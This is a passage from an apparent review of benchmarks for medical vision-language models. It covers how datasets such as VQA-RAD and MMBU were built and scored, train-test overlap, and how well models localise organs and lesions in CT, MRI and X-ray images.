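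Preparing the images can also make a question harder. For MedSG-Bench, which contains 9,630 location questions about sets of two to six images, Yue and colleagues resized every image to 336 by 336 pixels and stretched its brightness values to a standard range. Resizing shrinks a lesion 20 pixels wide in a 512-pixel slice to about 13 pixels. If a CT slice still has values from −1000 to 1500 HU, stretching leaves an average liver and kidney about 3 shades of grey apart, compared with 19 in the soft-tissue window.

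### Checking the answers

The volunteers who rephrased a VQA-RAD question also had to answer it, which served as a built-in check. Pairs of people reviewed 1,691 of the 2,248 original and rephrased questions, and the seven pairs' agreement scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. For 280 question-and-answer pairs, the team had to go back to the case records or ask expert radiologists. The other quarter of the questions had no second review, but Lau and colleagues still used them for both training and testing.

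Specialists spent 60 hours on VQA-RAD, or about a minute per question. At that rate, OmniMedVQA would have taken more than 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Hu and colleagues mention further inspections but don't say how many questions people checked or corrected. Some smaller sets were checked more thoroughly. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* reports that a radiologist reviewed all the reference answers for the 500 test questions of VQA-Med 2019.

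Converted sets also contain any errors in their sources. If a skin photograph has the wrong diagnosis in the original dataset, the question made from it has the wrong answer, and proofreading the question won't reveal the mistake.

### How MMBU came about

MMBU (2026), the collection of 410 biomedical image datasets described in the previous section, is the largest attempt so far to convert existing data more carefully. D'Cunha and colleagues began with a list of the specialties, image types and body parts the test should cover. Two clinicians, two laboratory scientists and two bioinformaticians wrote the list and revised it in four rounds.

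The team then looked for datasets to fill the list. Each dataset had to be public with a clear licence, have sharp images without processing artefacts, and have labels from people rather than from a language model. The team excluded datasets that developers often use to train medical VLMs, such as those made from figures in the scientific literature. Team members proposed 122 datasets. To fill the gaps, they built a software agent that searched public repositories such as Zenodo and Kaggle, and four people checked what it found. This added about 1,200 candidates. Five experts then removed datasets with missing labels, damaged files or unclear licences, which left 440. The team kept 410 of them, of which 250 have a category for each image, 84 have masks and 76 have boxes.

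For each dataset, annotators recorded up to 13 details, including the specimen, the body part, the stain and the institution that took the images. Testers can use these details to see whether a model does worse on images from a particular hospital or type of microscope. The team also converted all files to PNG, so models get a CT slice in whatever window the conversion produced.

Every question comes in three versions. The first uses the same general wording for all datasets. The second adds the type of image, such as CT. For the third, annotators filled a template with the recorded details, such as "T1-weighted MRI of the brain". They had to avoid disease names, clinical outcomes and any wording that hints at cancer, since these could give the answer away. Three experts then reviewed the datasets, templates and details again.

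There are four tasks: naming the whole image, naming what is inside a marked box, naming what is inside a marked mask, and finding a named target. Each has a closed form, in which the model chooses from given answers, and an open form, in which it has to produce the name or box. This gives eight formats, or 24 counting the three wordings of each. No format requires the model to draw a mask.

The team selected a hard set of 12,465 open questions from about 25,000 questions with full details. It published 3,162 of these hard questions with answers and kept the other 9,303 private so that developers can't train on them. All nine models with results on both parts scored lower on the private one. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 37.0 per cent on the public part and 33.6 per cent on the private part. The two parts draw on different datasets, so the lower scores don't establish that models had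 seen the public questions. D'Cunha and colleagues also warn against reading the difference as a measure of difficulty. Because most of the underlying datasets are public, a model may have trained on some of the images in the private part, even though its developers never saw the questions.

The test set's quality also depends on who built it. Two of the eight annotators, a pathologist and a surgeon, had ten or more years of experience, and the other six were biomedical engineers and informaticians with one to five years. The diagnoses came from the original datasets, but the annotators had to judge whether each dataset's labels and descriptions made sense.

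### How scoring changes the result

A model may be able to identify the right answer to a closed question but give it in the wrong form. Many of the medical models that Hu and colleagues tested in 2024 gave replies that were not among the options. The team therefore scored each model in two ways. In one, a program compared the model's reply with each option and took the most similar one as its choice. In the other, the program ignored the reply and calculated which option the model assigned the highest probability.

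The two methods gave very different results. BLIP-2, the best model overall, scored 50.7 per cent with the first method and 33.4 per cent with the second. Guessing would score 28.3 per cent. On questions about the type of image, InstructBLIP fell from 70.6 to 24.8 per cent, while on questions about the severity of lesions, mPLUG-Owl rose from 38.5 to 77.0 per cent. These are old models, and newer ones follow instructions much better, but the example shows that a score means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated.

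Open questions are harder to score, because the same answer can take many forms. Lau and colleagues scored their early models by hand, giving full marks for any answer that fitted the question and half marks for a partly right one. "Right lung" got half a mark if the correct answer was the right upper lobe. They also tried BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts matching words. On the closed questions, always answering "no" was right 48.9 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent for the best trained model. But the constant "no" got a BLEU score of 0.83, and the trained model got 0.17.

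Many later teams wrote rules for matching replies to reference answers. Chen and colleagues tested recent models on VQA-RAD and SLAKE. When the reference answer to an open question was longer than three words, they accepted a reply that covered 30 per cent of those words, allowing for synonyms. They also lowered the score for mixing up left and right. Under the 30 per cent rule, "a normal loop of bowel" passes as a match for the VQA-RAD answer "blind-ending loop of bowel arising from the cecum", although it misses the abnormality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no person has validated their matching.

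A language model can judge such cases more sensibly. In MMBU, the judge is given only the reply and the reference answer, and is instructed to check for differences in negation, side of the body, severity and certainty. Without the image, it can't detect when a reply is right and the reference wrong. D'Cunha and colleagues used Qwen3-32B for their main comparison and also tried two other judges. For a later comparison with fuller prompts they used Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did best overall. Claude Sonnet 5 could favour Claude Opus 5.5 because the same company makes both, so the same ranking from another company's judge would be reassuring.

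These choices can matter more than the choice of model. When naming the contents of a mask without answer options, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.086 in the main comparison and 0.345 in the later one. The later comparison used detailed questions, step-by-step reasoning and a different judge, and it reported plain accuracy instead of F1, so it's unclear how much each change contributed. D'Cunha and colleagues say the difference shouldn't be attributed to the models' ability alone.

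Models almost always do better on closed questions than on open ones. On SLAKE, GPT-5.5 answered 80.1 per cent of the closed questions correctly and 47.6 per cent of the open ones, in the tests by Chen and colleagues. But these are different questions. The closed ones are mostly about whether an organ is present, and the open ones may ask what is wrong with it. MMBU is more informative here because it has the same tasks in both forms. These are the average F1 scores lost by 21 models when the options disappeared:

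| Task in MMBU | Average loss in F1 without options |
|---|---|
| Naming the whole image | 0.241 |
| Naming what is in a marked mask | 0.245 |
| Naming what is in a marked box | 0.077 |
| Finding a named target | 0.040 |

The small drop in scores for finding a target is not a good sign, because most models' scores had little room to fall. Only one of the 21 models beat guessing even when given several boxes to choose from.

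Lucky guesses explain part of the gap. In the later comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 named 58.0 per cent of whole images with options and 32.2 per cent without. Random choice scores about 20 per cent on this task, and correcting for it with the formula from the previous section lowers 58.0 to about 48, which still leaves a gap of about 16 points. The options probably also help by supplying a name that the model can recognise but would not produce unprompted, or by showing how specific the answer should be.

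For the contents of a mask, the same correction for guessing lowers the closed score from 55.7 to about 46 per cent, below the open score of 51.7. This calculation is rough because it uses the guessing rate from the main comparison, but it suggests that either the wrong options misled the model or the judge was generous with open answers.

### Training on the old sets

Test sets are usually divided into parts so that developers can train a model on one part and test it only on another. This works only if the parts are separate, and in VQA-RAD they overlap. Lau and colleagues chose 300 of the original questions at random for testing, added 151 rephrasings of them and left everything else for training. Each image has about ten questions, so nearly every test image also appears in the training part with other questions. The template versions of the test questions also stayed in the training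 part, so a model can train on a reworded test question about the same image. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) avoids this overlap with a different division, in which no image appears in more than one part.

SLAKE and PathVQA are cleaner because their teams split them by image. Liu and colleagues, who built SLAKE, also made sure that every answer in its test part occurs in its training part, since VQA systems at that time chose from a fixed list of answers. A model trained on SLAKE can therefore learn all the possible answers and their usual phrasing.

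Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general open model, on 7,765 questions from the two radiology sets, about three quarters of them from SLAKE. The model's score on SLAKE's open questions rose from 37.2 to 80.0 per cent, while GPT-5.5, which had no such training, scored 47.6 per cent. On VQA-RAD's open questions, the trained model's score fell from 38.1 to 29.0 per cent. Both scores should have risen if the model had become much better at reading scans, so it seems to have learned mainly how SLAKE's answers are phrased.

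This experiment used the training part openly and for its intended purpose. The problem arises when developers mix such training parts into the data for a general medical model and then cite its test scores as evidence that it understands medical images. According to D'Cunha and colleagues, LLaVA-Med and Lingshu, two families of medical VLMs, were trained on widely used training sets. The sets can also overlap in less obvious ways. VQA-Med 2019 and VQA-RAD both took their images from MedPix, so a model trained on one may have seen cases from the other.

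D'Cunha and colleagues compared general models with versions trained further on medical images and text. On PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, all the medically adapted versions did better than the originals. On the parts of MMBU that cover the same kinds of image, OctoMed again did better than its original, MedGemma did about the same, and the Lingshu models did worse.

The gains were also small across all of MMBU. The table shows F1 scores for choosing a label for the whole image from a set of options. Random choice scores 0.199.

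| Adapted model | Its score | General model it started from | Score of the general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoMed-7B | 0.351 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.249 |
| Lingshu-32B | 0.333 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.320 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.317 | Gemma-3-4B | 0.296 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.278 | Gemma-3-4B | 0.296 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.157 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.254 |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.150 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.249 |

Two adapted models scored below the 0.2 or so expected from random choice, probably because they often replied in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, which counts as wrong. Medical training may have damaged their ability to follow instructions, as Hu and colleagues suspected of the older medical models. On individual questions, an adapted model and the general model it was built from usually got the same result. MedGemma-4B, for example, did better than its general counterpart on 18.7 per cent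 of the questions and worse on 13.4 per cent.

The adapted models may have gained less on MMBU than on the old sets because they had trained on data similar to the old sets. D'Cunha and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation but stress that their comparison can't separate it from other differences between the tests. MMBU has different images, differently worded questions and stricter rules about what a question may reveal, and any of these could shrink a gain. Isolating the cause would require adapting two copies of the same model, one with the old sets' training parts and one without, and testing both on both kinds of set. If only the copy with the old training parts improved on the old tests, contamination would be the likely cause.

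## How well models locate organs and lesions

GPT-5.5 answered 80 per cent of SLAKE's closed questions correctly, but many of those are only about whether an organ is in the picture. Chen and colleagues also asked it to draw boxes around named organs and lesions in SLAKE images, and only 18 per cent of its boxes overlapped the target well enough to count as correct.

### Boxes on single images

The box test has 418 requests about 168 images, such as "Locate the liver". The prompt instructed the model to act as an expert radiologist, gave the image's width and height, and required the answer as four numbers. All models got the same prompt, and the same program read their replies.

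| Model | Acc@0.5 (%) | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.2 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.9 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.9 | 0.16 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 4.3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.1 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6 | 0.11 |
| Centre box | 2.6 | 0.10 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.6 | 0.07 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.0 | 0.05 |

Grounding DINO detects objects described in words, but it was trained on everyday photographs. Lingshu and MedGemma, two VLMs adapted for medicine, both had a lower average IoU than a fixed box in the middle of the image.

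Chen and colleagues conclude that no off-the-shelf model they tested meaningfully beats the centre box, which seems too harsh on the top two. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each drew about seven times as many acceptable boxes as this baseline, a difference very unlikely to be luck over 418 requests. Their scores are still far too low for practical use. GPT-5.5's IoU gain over the centre box is only 16 per cent of the largest possible gain, and some of it may come from general knowledge of where livers usually lie.

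Unreadable replies had little effect on the scores, since the GPT and Gemini models wrote a valid box for 99 to 100 per cent of the requests. However, the prompt didn't use Gemini's usual coordinate system. If a Gemini model sometimes fell back on it, its boxes would still be readable but its score would be too low. Several models often put the box on the wrong side of the body, though GPT-5.5 never did.

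### Small targets

Chen and colleagues then sorted the targets by the area of the true box and split them into four groups of equal size. The table gives the average IoU in each group.

| Model | Smallest quarter | Second | Third | Largest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.056 | 0.191 | 0.285 | 0.438 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.102 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.193 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.033 | 0.123 | 0.178 | 0.310 |
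| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.016 | 0.106 | 0.119 | 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.012 | 0.056 | 0.115 | 0.261 |

GPT-5.5 scored almost eight times as high on the largest targets as on the smallest. Some of this gap comes from IoU, because the same error lowers the score more on a small target. A box near the middle of the image is also more likely to overlap a large target by chance. The centre box would probably score higher on the large targets too, but Chen and colleagues didn't split its score by size.

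Still, some errors are too large to blame on the measure. On one CT slice with a small lung cancer, four of the five models drew boxes that missed the lesion completely, some in the wrong lung. The fifth, Gemini 3 Flash, found it with an IoU of 0.54. On a chest X-ray with an enlarged heart, all five boxes overlapped the heart, with IoUs from 0.34 to 0.74.

Gemini 3 Flash doesn't fit the general pattern. It was the best model on the smallest targets and did slightly worse on the largest targets than on mid-sized ones, so target size can't be the whole explanation.

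The low scores on small targets matter most in practice. Doctors already know where the liver is, so a localization tool is mainly useful for finding lesions they might overlook.

### Choosing a box and writing one

MMBU covers a much wider range of images, from X-rays to microscope images of cells. When a model must write its own box, the box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

In the main comparison of 21 models, Claude Opus 5 was the only one to beat random choice when picking from several boxes, with an F1 of 0.203 against 0.172. It also had the best score for written boxes, 0.143, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 with 0.075. None of the 16 models with downloadable weights scored above 0.047 there, and ten scored below 0.01.

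Some of the closed scores are too low for poor vision alone to explain. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.006, far below random choice, most likely because the scoring program of D'Cunha and colleagues again couldn't read most of its replies. For the weaker models, then, the main comparison partly measures whether a model replies in the expected format.

D'Cunha and colleagues also tested eight models on these questions in their later comparison with fuller prompts. These are the percentages of correct answers on the location questions:

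| Model | Choosing a box | Writing a box |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.8 | 29.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2 | 24.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 59.1 | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56.7 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 46.8 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.3 | 1.3 |

The scores here aren't comparable with those in the main comparison, so the rise from 0.203 to 61.2 per cent doesn't necessarily show progress. As with MMBU's naming tasks, the prompts and the measure differ. The later test also used only about 25,000 questions from the larger collection and has no confidence intervals. The change of judge model shouldn't matter for boxes, because a program can check the overlap.

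Claude Opus 5 was run unchanged in both tests, so its scores give some idea of how much the set-up matters. Its score for choosing a box rose from 0.203 to 0.488, while its score for writing one barely changed, from 0.143 to 0.140. Better prompts therefore seem to help a model pick from a list but not produce coordinates. However, this comparison covers only one model, and changes in the questions and the measure may have cancelled each other out.

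Comparisons within the later table are safer, and they show improvement. The share of acceptable written boxes rose from 14.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5, which dates from July 2026, to 24.3 per cent for its successor, Opus 5.5, which was in use by October. Claude Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line, also does better than Opus 5. Among OpenAI's models, the share rose from 18.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22.9 for GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra reached 29.6. Even the best model fails to write an acceptable box for about 70 per cent of the targets. Qwen3.8, the only model in the table with downloadable weights, almost always fails, though this may be partly due to the coordinate format.

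The MMBU leaderboard also lists a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. On the hard set of open questions, it scored 33.8 per cent on the public part and 29.8 per cent on the private part. That was 5 points more than GPT-6 Sol on each part, and third behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These scores combine naming things with finding them, and D'Cunha and colleagues give no separate location score for GPT-6.1 Sol, so it's unclear whether it draws better boxes.

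### Pointing at findings on chest X-rays

A model that can't draw a good box might still point to roughly the right place. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) tested this on 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients at Stanford Hospital. They cropped each X-ray to a square, shrank it to 256 by 256 pixels and drew a labelled eight-by-eight grid over it. They told the model which abnormality was present and asked for the one cell where it was most prominent. The answer was correct if at least half of that cell lay inside the radiologists' outline of the abnormality. In the 4.4 per cent of cases where no cell met this condition, any overlap was enough.

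Gosai and colleagues tested GPT-4 (the GPT-4o version of May 2024), GPT-5 and the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, and compared them with two earlier results on the same X-rays. In the first, three radiologists marked the findings independently of the two who drew the reference outlines. In the second, a neural network learned to diagnose X-rays from the same hospital's collection, and researchers computed which part of the image most influenced its diagnosis. The rule for both earlier results was slightly different, since the most representative point had to lie inside the outline.

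| Finding | Images | Random cell | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Diagnostic network | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 175 | 16.0 | 89.1 | 72.0 | 90.3 | 97.2 |
| Widened heart and central chest | 297 | 20.2 | 92.3 | 89.6 | 81.8 | 95.7 |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 177 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 48.6 | 50.1 | 87.0 |
| Fluid around the lung | 120 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 50.7 | 71.8 |
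| Lung lesion | 14 | 8.9 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 29.0 | 85.0 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 10 | 7.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 39.2 | 100.0 |
| Average of all nine findings | | 11.9 | 39.1 | 49.7 | 59.9 | 80.1 |

The two heart findings are the easiest because the heart is always in about the same place. For an enlarged heart, GPT-4 almost always chose a central cell, usually correctly. It also tended to choose a central cell for fluid in the lung tissue, often on top of the heart, but was right only 42 per cent of the time. A program that always gave the most common cell for each finding might match GPT-4 on the heart. The test's only baseline that ignores the image picks cells evenly at random, so its score of 11.9 per cent is easy to beat.

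GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4 on the enlarged heart but much better on findings whose position varies. Its mistakes were also more plausible. A radiologist reviewed the wrong answers on frontal X-rays, and on average 6.3 per cent of GPT-5's answers were in anatomically implausible places, compared with 18.0 per cent for GPT-4 and 29.9 per cent for MedGemma. But on one X-ray, both GPT models placed a pneumothorax in the shoulder.

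MedGemma averaged 17.7 per cent, about the same as Gemma 3, the general model Google built it from. With randomness turned off, it chose one of the same two neighbouring cells 96.7 per cent of the time, whatever the image showed. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised its average to 32.0 per cent, against 25.5 for Gemma 3 with the same examples, so its medical training seems to help once it has been shown how to do the task. GPT-5 rose only from 49.7 to 52.1 per cent with examples, and instructions to reason step by step didn't help it.

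The radiologists' average of 80.1 per cent fell short of perfect agreement. On areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, they scored 51.0 per cent, below the diagnostic network's 73.8. The scores for rarer findings come from very few X-rays. Only 10 images show a pneumothorax, so each answer shifts that score by 10 points. Shrinking the images may also have lowered the models' scores, because a 3000 by 2500 pixel X-ray keeps about a tenth of its resolution in each direction and the edge of a pneumothorax can be a very thin line.

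The models were always told that the finding was present, so the test doesn't measure how often they point to something on a healthy chest. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and the progress on MMBU suggests that current ones would do better, though perhaps mostly on the findings where GPT-5 already improved on GPT-4.

### Several images at once

Radiologists often compare images, for example to see whether a tumour has grown since the last scan. MedSG-Bench has eight kinds of location question and gives models two to six images at a time. In some questions, the model must find what differs between two images. In others, it must follow a structure from slice to slice, find the same structure from another angle or in another type of scan, or match a small patch to its place in the full image.

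The best existing model was Migician, which its developers trained to find things across several photographs. Its average IoU was 0.20 and its Acc@0.5 was 11.4 per cent, compared with 0.13 and 6.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Spotting differences between images was especially hard. Yue and colleagues made each image pair for these tasks by altering a single image, pasting in a patch or generating an artificial lesion, and the model had to draw a box around the change. Migician's average IoU on these tasks was about 0.15, and no other existing model reached 0.05.

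Larger models did not generally do better. The biggest version of InternVL2 had an average IoU of 0.07, while a version about a tenth of its size had 0.10. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medically adapted model, had 0.09, while the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 0.12. Yue and colleagues suspect that training on questions about whole images weakened HuatuoGPT-Vision's ability to locate things. Some of the low scores could come from coordinate formats instead. InternVL3-38B scored only 0.10 here, and its score in Rayeed and colleagues' animal test depended heavily on how they interpreted its coordinates.

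Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 188,000 examples of the same eight tasks. The resulting model, MedSeq-Grounder, reached an average IoU of 0.73 and an Acc@0.5 of 79.7 per cent, so a small general model can learn to produce accurate boxes on medical images if it sees enough of them. Its Acc@0.5 was about 94 per cent on the artificial differences, higher than on any other task except patch matching, but only 60 per cent on finding a structure from another angle. Pasted and generated lesions may leave traces that a model can learn to recognise and that a real change between two scans wouldn't have.

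The comparison includes no GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and all the models in it date from before the middle of 2025.

### Specialist networks

TotalSegmentator can only outline the structures on its list. Rokuss, Langenberg and colleagues (2025) built *VoxTell*, a segmentation network that takes a request in words, and trained it on more than 62,000 CT, MRI and PET scans (PET shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body) with masks for 1,087 structures and diseases. VoxTell is a U-Net whose expansion half receives the text at every stage, so the request can influence both the rough position and the fine outline. In their comparison, networks that received the text only at the last step had a Dice score of at most 0.55, compared with 0.62 for the same kind of network with text at five stages.

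VoxTell had an average Dice score of 0.71 on 11 datasets it had not trained on. It scored 0.98 on pelvic bones with fractures and 0.90 on lungs and airways, but 0.73 on liver lesions and 0.48 on tumours that had spread to the brain. On abdominal organs in children's CT scans, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.68 for TotalSegmentator.

The model's results were mixed for diseases missing from its training data. Its Dice score was 0.69 for tumours of the oesophagus, 0.40 for sarcomas (cancers of soft tissue) and 0.26 for bladder cancer. It also did poorly on the knee, which was rare in its training data. When prompted with a sentence from a radiology report about a lung tumour, it scored 0.50 on scans of 203 patients.

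These numbers are much better than the VLMs' scores on SLAKE, but the tasks differ. VoxTell receives a full three-dimensional scan, while SLAKE's images are single slices and X-rays. Its developers also trained it directly on masks, often of the same diseases. Its Dice score of 0.73 on liver lesions corresponds to an IoU of only about 0.57. That is still about ten times GPT-5.5's score on the smallest SLAKE targets.

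Specialist models also have trouble with small structures. *A4-MR* (2026) presents a medically trained model that predicts three-dimensional boxes for 13 organs in MRI scans. Its IoU was 0.75 to 0.81 for the liver, spleen and kidneys but only 0.42 to 0.52 for the adrenal glands and gallbladder, which is consistent with its encoder dividing the scan into blocks 8 voxels wide. The segmentation program MedSAM2 did better on the large organs, at 0.90 to 0.97, but it was given a box on the organ and didn't have to find it.

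*RadSight* gives a few sample answers from a medically trained VLM that writes boxes as text. For a pneumothorax on a chest X-ray, its box has an IoU of about 0.83 with the true one. The box from another medical model, Hulu-Med, covers more than half the width and height of the image and has an IoU of about 0.06. For the heart in a CT scan, all six of RadSight's numbers match the reference to two decimal places. Research teams choose such examples, so they are weak evidence of typical performance, but they show that a model can give precise locations by writing coordinates as text.

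### A brain model that names the place

Some localisation tests ask a model to name a region instead of drawing a box. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a VLM trained on more than 900,000 brain, head and neck scans from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. It processes a patient's complete examination, often hundreds of slices, and answers questions about it. Most of its localisation questions are multiple-choice, with six options for where in the brain an abnormality lies. A doctor would find "left frontal lobe" a useful answer, but a model can give it without identifying the lesion's edges.

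For public collections with lesion masks but no reports, the team determined each lesion's correct location by checking which brain region it overlapped, using regions outlined by a program. The team included only studies with lesions larger than the median for their collection. This makes the answers less ambiguous, but it also excludes the small targets on which models did worst in the box tests.

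Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 by an average of 15.9 percentage points across 17 combinations of task and dataset. This average includes questions about the appearance and diagnosis of lesions, so it doesn't measure localisation alone. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test the GPT-6 models.

They also tried misleading prompts on 320 scans that radiologists had reported as normal. When the question was neutral, GPT-5.4 avoided describing a serious abnormality 87.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 51.4 per cent when the question assumed a disease and named its location, while Neuro-VL stayed at about 97 per cent. Zhao and colleagues had included examples of false assumptions in Neuro-VL's training, which may explain much of the difference. This is one of the few tests here that penalise a model for finding something that isn't there.

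Neuro-VL estimates the size of brain tumours, which is the closest it comes to giving a bounding box. Its estimates were off by an average of 7 to 9 millimetres in each of the three dimensions. That may be acceptable for a large tumour, but it makes the estimate useless for one a centimetre wide.

### Breaking the search into steps

All the general models discussed so far had to find the target in a single step. In *RadContour*, Hamdi and Hinojosa (2026) got much better results from models with no medical adaptation by splitting the task into steps, roughly as a radiologist would.

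1. The model reads the request, looks at three overview slices and writes a plan. The plan includes the right display window, the expected size and appearance of the target, and structures that it could be confused with.
2. It looks at widely spaced slices through the whole scan and boxes the target wherever it appears. Then it does the same on closely spaced slices within that range.
3. On a few of these slices, it traces the outline as a series of points, using both the full slice and an enlarged crop.
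4. Ordinary software fills in the outlines between those slices and adjusts the edge to the brightness of the image.

In the first step, the model can choose the window before anyone converts the scan to pictures, which most tests don't allow. The search through the scan also matters. When Hamdi and Hinojosa had the same model outline every slice of ten pelvic CT scans separately, it marked bones on slices that didn't contain them and averaged a Dice score of 0.55. The step-by-step version scored 0.83 and needed 34 calls to the model per scan instead of 4,182.

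They compared it with VoxTell on nine datasets of tumours and other lesions, using increasingly capable Claude models. The table gives Dice scores for two of them.

| Target | VoxTell | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcoma (MRI) | 0.393 | 0.744 | 0.765 |
| Bladder cancer (MRI) | 0.233 | 0.418 | 0.430 |
| Oesophageal tumour (CT) | 0.691 | 0.000 | 0.822 |
| Breast cancer (PET) | 0.697 | 0.542 | 0.609 |
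| Lung tumour (PET) | 0.623 | 0.347 | 0.560 |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions (MRI) | 0.724 | 0.547 | 0.608 |
| Adrenal tumour (CT) | 0.767 | 0.659 | 0.583 |
| Liver lesions (CT) | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.593 |
| Brain metastases (MRI) | 0.467 | 0.235 | 0.316 |
| Average | 0.584 | 0.445 | 0.587 |

The tie between VoxTell and Claude Fable 5.2 depends on the oesophageal tumours, where the score rises from zero with Sonnet 5.5 to 0.822 with Fable 5.2. Without that collection, the averages are 0.571 for VoxTell and 0.558 for Fable 5.2. VoxTell also did worse here than in its developers' own tests, most of all on lung tumours (0.62 instead of 0.83). With the scores from Rokuss and colleagues, its average would be about 0.62. Hamdi and Hinojosa ran both methods on the same scans, though, so their comparison is fairer.

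The general model's advantage is clearest on diseases that VoxTell never trained on, such as sarcoma. Asking for "bladder cancer" instead of the collection's own label, "carcinoma", also raised the general model's score from 0.28 to 0.67, while VoxTell stayed below 0.30 with every wording. On five collections of organs, VoxTell scored 0.74 against Sonnet 5.5's 0.67. The two were close on large structures such as the lungs and liver, and most of the gap came from small and thin ones.

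Hamdi and Hinojosa ran the same procedure with 25 models from six developers on the ten pelvic scans, and the Dice scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.89. In every family of models, the newer generation did better. The newest models from three companies scored within about 0.01 of one another, and models with downloadable weights scored far lower. Pelvic bones are large and easy to see, so these scores are a weaker guide to how well models locate lesions. Even Fable 5.2 scored only 0.32 on brain metastases. The developers don't publish what their models trained on, so some of the public scans may have been in the training data.

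The method is expensive. Processing a scan costs about 14 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5, 1.50 dollars with Sonnet 5.5 and roughly ten times that with Fable 5.2. Because of this cost, Hamdi and Hinojosa didn't run their strongest model on the organ collections. Anthropic, which makes all three models, supported the work with a research grant.

Only 20 per cent of the Dice score still lost on organs was due to imprecise outlines inside a correct box. Most of the rest was lost on slices where the model had marked the wrong thing or had gone past the end of the organ. Poor boxes also limited a trained segmentation program, which scored 0.82 when given the true boxes and 0.49 when given the VLM's.

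## Left and right, relative position and unusual anatomy

Almost every scan in the tests so far shows organs in their usual places, so a model can often answer correctly without using the image. If the question is whether the liver is to the right of the stomach, "yes" is correct for nearly every patient. To find out whether a model uses the image, a tester needs images that differ from the usual anatomy, such as flipped slices or scans of patients with mirrored organs or only one kidney.

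*Do Medical Vision Models Reason About Anatomy?* (2026) counts a task as spatial reasoning only if it combines at least two measurements from one image and "cannot be answered from a fixed anatomical prior", that is, from knowing where organs normally are. Comparing the sizes of the two kidneys qualifies because the ratio varies between patients. Questions about relative position qualify less clearly because the arrangement of organs rarely does.

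Tests on normal anatomy can still catch failures. *SPARC-Rad* (Tripathi, Seker and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 questions that trainee radiologists wrote about CT, MRI and X-ray images from healthy people. If a model gets the side of the body wrong on these images, disease can't be the reason. A correct answer about an organ's position is harder to interpret, because the model may have used the image or relied only on general knowledge of anatomy.

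### Rotated and flipped slices

Wolf and colleagues built a test called MIRP to separate these two explanations. They took 4,878 slices from BTCV and AMOS, two public collections of abdominal CT scans, and located the organs with masks from TotalSegmentator. A program picked two structures at least 50 pixels apart and filled in a template to make questions such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?". The centres of the two masks determined the answer, and "yes" and "no" were equally common. The team also rotated and flipped the slices at random, so answers based on textbook anatomy would be right only about half the time.

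Wolf and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro, which are all old models now. The prompt told the models to rely on the image, not on anatomy. All four scored about 50 per cent. A model could get that score by guessing or by answering from its knowledge of anatomy, so the researchers marked the left–right answers a second time, against where organs usually are in the body.

| Model | Correct for the image shown (%) | Correct for normal anatomy (%) |
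|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 75.7 |
| Pixtral | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| Janus Pro | 49.0 | 49.3 |

GPT-4o's answers fitted a normal body three times out of four, whichever way round the slice was. Janus Pro seems to have guessed.

The team then marked the two organs with numbers, letters, or a red and a blue dot. When the question still named the organs, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?", GPT-4o reached only 60 per cent accuracy and Pixtral 55 per cent. When the question was "Is the letter A below the letter B?", GPT-4o rose to over 85 per cent. Pixtral reached 76 per cent with dots. The slices and markers were the same in both versions, so the organ names must have lowered the models' accuracy. This is the best evidence in the study that the models could compare the positions but relied on their knowledge of anatomy instead.

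This explanation fits the other two models, Janus Pro and Llama 3.2, less well. They still struggled on plain white images containing only markers, so they may have been unable to compare two positions at all.

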